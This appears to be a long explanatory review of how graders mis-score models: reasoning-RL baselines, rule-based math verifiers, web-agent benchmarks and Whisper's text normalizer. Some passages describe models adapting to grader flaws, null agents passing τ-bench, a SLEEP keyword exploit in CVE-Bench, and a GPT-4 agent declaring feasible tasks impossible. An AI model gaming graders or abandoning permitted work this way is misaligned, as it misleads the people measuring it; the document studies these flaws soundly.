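The trained model's score is nearly the same in all three rows, while the base model's varies by almost 30 points, so the size of the gain depends mostly on how well the evaluation measures the base model. Lyu's figures aren't enough to determine whether 38.0% was too low under SimpleRL-Zoo's own conditions, but they are a good reason to check.

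### Baselines that start too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu had raised this problem in a May 2025 essay about seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. Several of the papers reported large gains from surprisingly little information, such as random rewards, a single training problem or the model's own confidence. The essay compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's official score or a score from a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model. In quite a few, even the trained model scored below the untrained model's official or standardized score.

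The essay suggests several possible causes, including answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature and limits on reply length. If training mainly teaches a model to handle the evaluation's format, a better prompt or parser could produce the same gain without training. One of the criticized papers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 51.0% on MATH-500 before training, but the model scored about 64% in other evaluations.

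This argument is weakened by comparing scores from different setups. A better setup might also raise the trained model's score and leave the gain intact. Some of the official scores also came from prompts with solved examples, which the papers didn't always use. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully fair, but argue that a model with better reasoning should at least beat a baseline that needs no extra training. They ask researchers to release trained models and individual replies, so that others can score both models in the same way. Lyu's study scores four pairs of models this way, though on different benchmarks.

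Two of the criticized papers contain evidence on the objection. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, and the conference version keeps both figures. It attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the model. Clipping can strengthen the model's existing habits even if the rewards carry no information. This explains how a score could rise, but doesn't settle whether the starting score was too low.

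A follow-up post by the same team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, largely supports the critics on that point. The untrained model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with a meaningless prompt than with the default Qwen prompt, a gain almost as large as the one from training with random rewards.

In the other paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues report that training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. In the appendix, they examine whether the training does anything besides correct the format.

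### Rewarding the format alone

Wang and colleagues trained the model with a reward for any reply that contained a readable final answer, right or wrong. Its MATH-500 score rose by about 29 points, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose by about 11. Rewarding correct answers to 1,209 problems had raised the same scores by about 39 and 18 points. The format reward alone therefore produced roughly three-quarters of the gain on MATH-500 and three-fifths of the average gain.

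They conclude that much of the ordinary training gain also comes from fixing the format, but that correct rewards add a further gain. Training on the best single problem brought the model to 74.4% on MATH-500, about nine points above the result for format alone.

"Format" here includes whether the model gives a final answer at all, as well as whether it puts that answer in a box. In one example, the untrained model repeated the question and then the word "Highlight", and never gave a final answer. A reward for readable answers can teach a model to stop doing this and finish the problem, which may also produce more correct answers.

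Shao and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding format raised its MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, 47% of the gain from correct rewards. Random rewards raised the score even more, so these results don't show that 47% of the ordinary gain comes from format. Almost any training seems to help this model on this test, but the spurious rewards often failed to help models from other families.

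Memorization is another possible explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also report that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition. The cause is still disputed, but a gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak evidence that a training method works.

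Lyu found almost no format gain on mathematics with extractors that read only boxed answers. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the base and trained models both used a box in 96% to 97% of the replies with a readable answer. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who used a smaller model and a different prompt. The format gain from training is limited by how often the untrained model gets the format wrong under the prompt in use.

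### Correct answers that earn no reward

A grader that rejects correct answers also affects what a model learns. Gupta and Joshi show that random grading errors multiply the learning signal by 1 − α − β, where α is the false-positive rate and β is the false-negative rate, just as they shrink the measured gap between two models. A grader that rejects 15% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones leaves 85% of the signal.

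Models can often learn even when many of the rewards are wrong. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B's training, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

But real graders don't make random errors. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7B model write four replies to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, then graded the replies with Prime Verifier, a rule-based grader. They kept the 226,000 replies that contained a boxed answer but were marked wrong, and counted a reply as correct only if two language models both approved it. By this standard, 87,000 (38.5%) of the rejected replies were correct. A manual check of 200 found one mistake.

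The 38% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, but the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the model's responses, which makes the problem sound worse than it is. There were more than a million responses, and the 87,000 that were wrongly rejected are less than 9% of them.

The most common cause of these rejections was that the answer or the gold answer contained ordinary words. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The rejections therefore fall mostly on certain kinds of problems. Rule-based graders do even worse outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that these graders accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

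Xu and colleagues also tracked the errors during training on 5,000 difficult problems, with eight replies to each. On average, about 20% of the replies were correct but rejected by the grader. Early in training, the grader found no correct reply for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. If all eight replies get a reward of 0, each reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. So the model learned nothing from about 15% of the problems, even though it had answered each of them correctly at least once.

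To fix this, they trained a small language model, TinyV, to review only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. TinyV added 6% to the training cost. The table shows results, in percent, for models trained with the rules alone and with TinyV added.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
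| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

Most of the improvement was on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, which Xu and colleagues selected for that reason. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The models were also trained on problems where the rules had already rejected correct answers, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary training set.

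The test scores may understate the benefit, though. Xu and colleagues used language models to grade HardVerify-Math but Prime Verifier to grade the other three tests. If training with TinyV encouraged correct answers in forms that Prime Verifier can't parse, those answers wouldn't count toward those three scores.

Other repairs have produced modest gains. Gupta and Joshi report that one combination of rules and a model judge added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Another grader, far more accurate than Math-Verify, added only 0.8 points when it supplied the rewards.

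Models likely adapt to a grader's errors during training. In one experiment, a model switched to Chinese because the grader rejected answers in English. In another, a model started putting its answers in boxes so that Math-Verify would accept them. Once a model has found a form that the grader accepts, the grader's original errors have little effect on its score.

A model can adapt to a grader only if the grader accepts some form of the correct answer. When the grader rejects correct answers across a whole subject area, the model stops improving there. Many developers avoid this problem by training only on questions with easily checked answers, but that can also lead to lower scores. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 such questions, and it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math. Training on harder-to-check questions with the same rule-based grader gave 58.6%, even though the grader rejected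 some correct answers.

A more lenient grader can do more harm if it accepts wrong answers that the model can learn to produce. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the grader wrongly rewarded the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the grader was correct. Gupta and Joshi note that the TinyV paper doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, so its gains are evidence that the repair worked in those runs but not that it would stay safe in longer ones.

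## Web and research agents failed for correct work

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It clicks, types or runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Its work may end in a written answer, a forum post, a changed setting or an open web page. Such a task can usually be completed correctly in several ways, and whoever writes the grader has to anticipate them. Many agent benchmarks still rely on string comparison for much of their grading.

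### How WebArena checks a task

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, its administration pages, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map, and wrote 812 tasks for agents to carry out on them. The graders check three kinds of result:

| What the grader checks | Example task | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Find the name and email of the customer with a given phone number | The reply contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
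| Web address | Open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to me | The address of the open page equals a stored address |
| State of the site | Post to ask whether I need a car in NYC | The latest post is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

To check the state of a site, a short program fetches the relevant text from a page or database. The grader then compares that text with stored keywords, so the results of many of these tasks also depend on string matching.

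Exact match, one of WebArena's three ways to match text, requires the reply to be identical to the gold answer. One task asks which customer has cancelled the most orders, and the gold answer is "Samantha Jones", so the reply "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails.

Must-include only requires the gold answer to appear somewhere in the text. It tolerates extra words, so it would accept a reply that lists every customer in the shop. It can still reject good work. For example, a post in the right forum that asks "Do I need a car in New York?" does what the user wanted but fails, while "Nobody needs a car in NYC" passes.

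Fuzzy match uses a language model, originally GPT-4, to judge whether the reply means the same as the gold answer, so it can accept "2 hour 58 minutes" for "2h58min". Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. They also tested it on 1,800 rewritten dates and durations, and it made no mistakes. That test was easy, though, because only the format varied. The model can still make mistakes when it has to add up numbers in the reply.

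Comparing web addresses can also reject correct work, because the same list of merge requests may appear at a slightly different address if the agent has sorted it. Other benchmarks reuse these rules. For example, *WebChoreArena* (2025), which tests agents on tedious web chores, uses the same three text matchers and the same kinds of address and page checks.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 published runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. The runs came from WebArena, VisualWebArena (which adds tasks that depend on images), AssistantBench (questions about the live web), OSWorld (tasks in desktop software) and WorkArena (office tasks in the business software ServiceNow).

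Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, read each run with its screenshots and judged whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and a sample of 30 on which they had agreed. For the other 46 runs, the models' shared verdict was final.

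| Benchmark | Failed runs | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's string matching rejected correct answers, such as a list of five book recommendations from a forum. On AssistantBench, the agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A better string matcher would help only with WebArena's problem. One of the broken OSWorld tasks required agents to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

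WorkArena's graders check particular fields of database records, which leaves little room for differences in wording. This may explain why the audit found no wrong verdicts in its 24 WorkArena runs, but that sample is too small to show that they are very rare. The method Dong and colleagues use for their overall interval gives a wrong-verdict rate of 0% to 14% for WorkArena and 10% to 42% for WebArena.

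The 95% interval for the overall 15.3% is 10.4% to 22.0%, excluding uncertainty about the reviewers' own judgments. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts called wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one human group. Reviewers also need good records, since without screenshots GPT-5.5 found eight false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten.

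### GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite

The second audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), examined one benchmark in more depth. It ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, in four settings. The agent could take up to 15 or 25 steps and always kept structured notes on its progress. In two of the settings, it also received a written guide to the procedure.

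Reviewers then examined every failed run. They changed a failure to a success only if the page, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had done what the user asked. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text and lists in a different order, but not the agent's own claim to have finished. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran it, so the reviewers kept the failure even though the agent's notes recorded substantial progress.

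| Setting | Original score | After review | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, 15 steps | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 5.45 |
| Notes and guide, 15 steps | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 7.27 |
| Notes, 25 steps | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 8.49 |
| Notes and guide, 25 steps | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 7.27 |

In total, the review overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10%. That is close to the 10.7% of failures that Dong and colleagues classed as false negatives across their five benchmarks, and at the low end of the range for their 23 WebArena runs.

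The error looks larger as a share of correct runs than as a share of failures. If every run the grader accepted was correct, it rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of correct runs, depending on the setting. This variation distorted comparisons between settings. In the original scores, the agent without a guide succeeded on six fewer tasks when it was allowed more steps. After the review, the drop was one task. A developer who trusted the original scores might have concluded that the longer limit was harmful.

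The corrected scores don't show which setting is best either. Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and the guide's benefit was not statistically significant with either step limit. Some of the corrections also involve judgment. In one run, the agent found a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes but then used an invalid format for its final action. Whether that should count as a failure depends on whether the test is meant to measure formatting, as with the boxed answers on MATH-Hard.

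### Why reviewing failures is not enough

Both audits covered only runs that the grader had failed, so they could find false negatives but not false positives, which are among the runs that passed. The corrections could therefore only raise scores. The best setting in the second audit rose from 51 successes to 63, but nobody checked the original 51. If five of those were false positives, the true number would be 58. Dong and colleagues say that their audit leaves this question open.

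To find out which kind of error is more common, reviewers have to look at successes as well. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) did this for 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models, across five benchmarks. An expert reviewed every run. The rule-based graders tended to report too few successes, which suggests that false negatives outnumbered false positives for those agents. (Dong and colleagues took 93 of their 150 failed runs from this collection.)

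However, an average over ordinary agents doesn't show how easily an agent could exploit a grader. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions about a benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting. Its questions on string matching cover whether the grader recognizes equivalent expressions, tolerates extra words and detects a "not" in front of the answer, and whether an agent could pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found grading flaws in seven, including weak unit tests in coding benchmarks.

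### Credit for doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues found the largest false positives in string and state matching in τ-bench, which tests agents as customer service representatives for an airline and a shop. The grader compares the database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state. For some tasks, it also checks the agent's replies for required text.

Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse. Since a refusal leaves the database unchanged, an agent that returns an empty reply passes as well. Zhu and colleagues tested two agents that made no attempt to help the customer:

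| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Shop tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Prints the whole database | 40% | 9.6% |

The agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, beating one based on GPT-4o, which solved 35%. The agent that printed the database did slightly better because its output contained the text that must-include matching required. A real agent is unlikely to behave like either, but the results show that a score of 38% on these tasks is no evidence of skill.

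WebArena has a similar but smaller problem. Some of its tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number the shop doesn't publish, and their gold answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the model judge accepted an empty reply on these tasks, so an agent that did nothing could pass 4.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

Agents can also earn points on impossible tasks by giving up too readily. In the original WebArena experiments, one version of GPT-4 had instructions to stop if a task seemed impossible. Its published success rates correspond to 95 tasks scored as successes, 28 of which were impossible. But it also declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, so it may have passed many of the 28 because it gave up easily, not because it understood the site.

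Another error came from the model judge's arithmetic. In one WebArena task, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The gold answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive eight, which makes 53, and the judge accepted it. Must-include matching would have rejected this reply because it doesn't contain "63", but it would also have rejected a correct reply that listed 55 minutes and eight minutes without adding them.

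Zhu and colleagues estimate that such errors inflate agents' performance on WebArena by 1.4% to 5.2%. This would offset part of the success that Gan and colleagues recovered, but nobody has measured both kinds of error on the same runs.

Checking a system's state doesn't remove the problem if the check relies on string matching. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test from some of the same researchers, includes an attack in which the agent makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right. The grader searched the database's log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points until the developers fixed it.

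### CORE-Bench: two reasons for one jump

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. An agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, installs the necessary software, runs the code and answers questions about the output. In late 2025, the best reported score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% in about a week, with no change to the model. The benchmark's maintainers explained why in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

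The first part of the increase came from changing the scaffold, the software around the model. The maintainers had used their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the model with Anthropic's Claude Code instead, and the score rose to 78% under the same automatic grading. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has results for four models with both scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
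|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |

These are single runs, and the percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, so differences of ten points could be due to chance, but Opus 4.5's gain of almost 36 points is too large for that. The maintainers don't know why it gained so much more than the other models. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned it to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weak models but hinder strong ones.

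The second part, from 78% to 95%, came from re-scoring. The maintainers checked the agent's answers by hand, marked eight as correct and removed one task that was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The percentages imply a change from 35 successes in 45 tasks to 42 in 44, a net gain of seven, so one of the nine affected tasks must already have counted as a success. Whichever task that was, the agent was at fault in only two of its ten recorded failures.

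The maintainers report this manual check only for the run with Claude Code. Some of the CORE-Agent failures may also have been grading errors, so the true difference between the two scaffolds could be larger or smaller than 36 points. The other models on the leaderboard still have their automatic scores, so the 95% isn't directly comparable with theirs.

### A tolerance of zero

Some of the grading errors came from an attempt to be fair. Repeated runs of scientific code can give slightly different results, so the maintainers ran each task three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result. The grader accepted any answer within that range. The standard formula for three runs is

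accepted range = m ± 4.97s,

where m is the average of the three results and s is their standard deviation. If the runs give 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, then s is 0.01 and the grader accepts anything from about 0.76 to 0.86. But if all three runs give exactly the same number, s is zero and the grader accepts only that number.

Computers store most decimal numbers as floating-point approximations, so the last digits of a result can depend on the order of the calculations. In Python, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. An agent could therefore reproduce a result correctly but fail because of a difference in a late decimal place. The grader was strictest on the papers whose results were easiest to reproduce. A small minimum tolerance would have prevented such failures.

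Other tasks had unclear instructions, and the grader accepted only one of several reasonable interpretations.

### Why the errors surfaced late

When the maintainers created CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and these errors were hard to notice. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If p is again the true accuracy and β the false-negative rate, then false negatives make up

pβ / (pβ + 1 − p)

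of all recorded failures, assuming that the grader accepts no wrong answers. Suppose β is 17%. If the agent solves 20% of the tasks, only 4% of its failures are grading errors, and someone who reads a few failed runs will probably see none. If it solves 95%, the share is 76%.

The maintainers also point out that Opus 4.5 often solved a task with a valid method they hadn't expected, and the grader rejected the result. The false-negative rate can therefore rise as agents improve, which makes progress look slower than it is. For this reason, the maintainers recommend checking a benchmark's last unsolved tasks by hand.

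Benchmarks that use live websites can also break when those sites change. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because the graders relied on page elements that had moved or disappeared. They report that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 points across the 46 tasks. Since 13 is 28% of 46, this is the largest possible loss, and it is correct only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13 broken tasks.

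### Comparing answers by type

*WebArena Verified* (2025), ServiceNow's repair of WebArena, reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring matching with comparisons that depend on the type of answer. For a duration, the grader can convert "2h58min" and "2:58" to 178 minutes and compare the numbers. Without a type, "2:58" could also be a time of day. For a list, the grader can ignore order but reject extra items, so an agent can't pass by listing everything.

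This is still canonicalization, but it uses a different function for each type of answer. A single function would have to treat "2:58" the same way wherever it appears.

Agents also have to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields. The documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* lists fields for the kind of task, the outcome and any data the agent retrieved. If the agent can't complete a task, it has to give a reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", whereas the original benchmark accepted "N/A" in every case. An empty reply no longer fits the format. An agent can fail for writing invalid JSON, though ServiceNow says modern models rarely do.

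These changes reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one agent that *WebArena Verified* tested. If that is a relative reduction, most of the false negatives remained. The figure also covers all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the typed comparison contributed.

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark that tests agents on websites designed to look like those of different eras, reports that its rule-based graders agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of the runs used as training examples. But the agent that produced these runs had step-by-step plans edited by people, and the judge marked 757 of its 768 runs as successful, so a grader that accepted everything would have agreed with the judge 98.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the rules rarely reject correct work by this agent, but 11 failures are too few to show how often the rules accept wrong answers.

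### New rules, new false negatives

A stricter grader can introduce its own errors. For tasks that change something on a website, WebArena Verified checks for the request that the browser sends, such as the one that submits a new forum post. This works for agents that click through pages, but *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that uses the sites' programming interfaces directly. Baya can create the right post without sending the expected browser request, so the grader doesn't count this as a success. The researchers kept the clarified instructions but went back to WebArena's original checks of the result for these tasks.

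*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026), a newer benchmark, divides each of 300 tasks into human-written requirements. If a requirement has one unambiguous result, such as an exact name, a fixed rule alone grades it. Otherwise, the benchmark first checks the website's data or the answer text, then looks for patterns in the agent's actions, and finally uses a model judge. The agent meets the requirement as soon as one of these three checks passes, so a correct but unexpected solution that fails one check can still pass a later one.

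So does a wrong one. Suppose each grader rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 5% of wrong work, and their errors are independent. All three together then reject only 0.1% of correct work, but they accept

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

of wrong work. Real graders' errors are probably not independent, and an agent has to meet every requirement to pass a task, which makes it harder for wrong work to succeed. But reviewers still need to check a sample of the successes as well as the failures.

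## A speech-scoring normalizer that deletes vowel signs

In most of the cases so far, the grader's main fault was rejecting correct answers. The normalizer that OpenAI released with Whisper, its speech recognition model, tends to let wrong answers pass instead. In Hindi, Malayalam and several other languages, it deletes part of the spelling before scoring, so a system can write the wrong word and still get credit.

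### Word error rate

A speech recognition system turns recorded speech into text. Evaluators compare that text with a reference transcript, usually by word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose the reference is "the train leaves at nine tonight" and the system writes "the rain leaves nine tonight okay". It replaced one word, left out one and added one, so its WER is 3/6, or 50%. Added words can push the rate above 100%. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026) notes that this happens when a model gets stuck in a loop.

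Now suppose the system writes "The train leaves at 9 tonight." Every word is right, but "The", "9" and "tonight." don't match the reference, so the WER is again 50%. Evaluators normalize both texts to avoid this. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, explain that before Whisper most systems produced text without capitals or punctuation. Whisper produces both, so its output needed more cleaning before scoring.

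OpenAI wrote a detailed normalizer for English that expands contractions and converts number words to digits, among other things. It had no such rules for the dozens of other languages that Whisper transcribes, so it used one basic normalizer for all of them.

### How a vowel sign becomes a space

The Linux distribution Debian hosts a copy of the code. The basic normalizer lowercases the text, deletes anything in brackets and applies Unicode NFKC normalization. It then replaces every mark, symbol and punctuation character (Unicode categories beginning with M, S and P) with a space, and shortens each run of white space to a single space. Marks are characters that attach to another character.

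In the Latin alphabet, most marks are accents, and the normalizer usually keeps them. NFKC first merges an "a" and its two dots into the single character "ä", which Unicode classes as a letter. A comment in the code accordingly describes the function as "keeping diacritics".

Hindi vowel signs are marks too. A Hindi consonant letter carries a built-in "a" sound, and an attached sign changes that vowel. Unicode has no single character for a consonant with its vowel sign, so NFKC leaves the two separate and the next step turns the sign into a space. The words दिन (din, "day") and दान (dān, "gift") both become "द न", two consonants separated by a space. If the speaker says "din" and the system writes "dān", the normalized texts are identical.

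The gap also changes the score by breaking words into pieces. Manohar and colleagues give the two-word Malayalam sentence ഇതൊരു ഉദാഹരണമാണ് ("This is an example"), which normalization turns into the five fragments ഇത ര ഉദ ഹരണമ ണ. The table shows how a single mistake would affect the score, with punctuation already removed.

| Mistake | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| One consonant replaced by another | 1/2 = 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
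| One vowel sign replaced by another | 1/2 = 50% | 0/5 = 0% |
| A vowel sign missing in the middle of a word | 1/2 = 50% | 2/5 = 40% |

A wrong consonant now makes one fragment wrong, and the rest of the word counts as correct. A missing vowel sign still adds to the error count because it joins two fragments into one.

### How far the error rates fell

Two blog posts had described the problem before the 2024 study. In *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages*, thennal10 quoted the code and pointed out that marks are mostly diacritics, chiefly in South Asian languages. Deepgram competes with OpenAI, but its post, *How OpenAI's Text Normalization Hides Whisper's True Word Error Rate*, quoted OpenAI's own paper, which states the rule in an appendix. OpenAI had noticed that normalization cut the WER on some datasets by up to 50%, and attributed this mostly to quirks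 in the transcripts, such as spaces inside contractions.

Manohar and colleagues then measured the effect by scoring Whisper-small's transcripts of FLEURS, a multilingual set of recordings, with and without OpenAI's normalization. They did the same with versions of the model that developers had fine-tuned (trained further) for each language. The falls in error rate are in percentage points.

| Language | Fall, original model | Fall, fine-tuned model |
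|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

The original model's Malayalam figure is large but not very informative, because its WER was 287.4% before normalization and the transcripts were useless either way. The fine-tuned models matter more. Deepgram considers a speech model useful at a WER of about 30%, and normalization lowered the fine-tuned Malayalam model's WER by more than 30 percentage points.

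Some of each fall in error rate is legitimate, since the raw transcripts contained punctuation. The study didn't score the same transcripts with a normalizer that removes punctuation but keeps vowel signs, so its results don't show exactly how much of each fall is false credit. The falls in English and Finnish suggest that ordinary cleaning lowers the error rate by a few points, which would not account for most of the fall in Tamil and Malayalam.

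Testing in English and Finnish would not have revealed the fault, even though Finnish has many accented letters. Manohar and colleagues also compared a sentence in each language with its normalized version, using METEOR, which measures text similarity from 0 to 1. English scored 0.97 and Finnish 0.95, but Hindi scored 0.38, and Tamil, Malayalam and Thai all scored 0. Thai has no spaces between words, so the normalizer fills it with gaps. This check needs no recordings or model, and anyone could have run it before releasing the code.

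By 2024, other speech-model developers had adopted the routine, including Meta for MMS and Seamless and AssemblyAI for Conformer-1. A developer that kept the vowel signs would therefore report a higher error rate than a competitor that deleted them, even if their transcripts were equally good.

### What evaluators use now

The basic normalizer is still in use, though often where it does little harm. *Flavors of Moonshine* (2025) applies it to Ukrainian, Vietnamese and Chinese. Vietnamese accents survive because Unicode has a single character for each accented letter, and NFKC converts the text to those characters before the normalizer removes marks. kurianbenoy's *whisper_normalizer*, a Python package that offers the code separately, now carries a warning that the normalizer can cause problems in Indic languages.

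The main public ranking of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems is Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes 86 systems as of March 2026. The multilingual ranking then covered only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, so it included no Indic vowel signs.

The leaderboard's multilingual normalizer has a related fault, however. Hugging Face copied most of the code from Whisper, but its version deletes accents from letters by default. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), which describes two NVIDIA models scored this way, says the aim is consistency across languages. As a result, German "schön" (beautiful) becomes "schon" (already), and Portuguese "avó" (grandmother) and "avô" (grandfather) both become "avo". These words sound different, so confusing them is a recognition error that the score misses.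 Such pairs are probably too rare to change an average much. In Hindi, the same code would still turn both दिन and दान into "द न", because it deletes only one class of marks and replaces the others with spaces.

Hugging Face chose a different method when it added Hindi to its speech recognition leaderboard. In *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, Bezzam, Banga and colleagues score Hindi with transcript lattices, which are references that allow more than one legitimate way to write what the speaker said. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) explains why this is necessary. A Hindi speaker may use the English word "doctor" mid-sentence, and a transcriber may write it in Hindi script one day and in Latin letters the next. Josh Talks' benchmark covers 15 Indian languages and accepts such variants. By this measure, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 model has error rates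 from 5.9% in Hindi to 19.6% in Telugu, according to Josh Talks' *Benchmark Report*.

A list of accepted variants allows only the differences that someone has approved, while deleting a class of characters removes every difference that involves them. Making the list takes far more work and requires people who know the language.

Normalizers written for particular languages also involve judgment. *Structured Sparsity and Weight-adaptive Pruning for Memory and Compute efficient Whisper models* (2025) uses one for Hindi that keeps most diacritics but treats short and long "i" as the same. If that rule extends to vowel signs, it merges दिन ("day") with दीन ("poor"). Error rates computed with this normalizer fall between those from Whisper's normalizer and those from an existing Indic one.

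*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) adapts a Hindi normalizer to Telugu and Odia, using tables that match number words to digits. No native speaker has reviewed those tables, so the paper warns against comparing its error rates in these languages with figures from other sources. It describes comparisons between models as safe because the same normalizer processes both. But a wrong table entry could raise the error rate of a model that writes numbers as words without affecting one that writes digits.

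Number formatting can also make a system look worse than it is. The basic normalizer doesn't convert number words, so outside English a system is marked wrong if it writes "20" where the reference has the word for twenty. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) examines this in several languages and notes that converting numbers is much harder in Polish than in English because Polish words change their endings so often.

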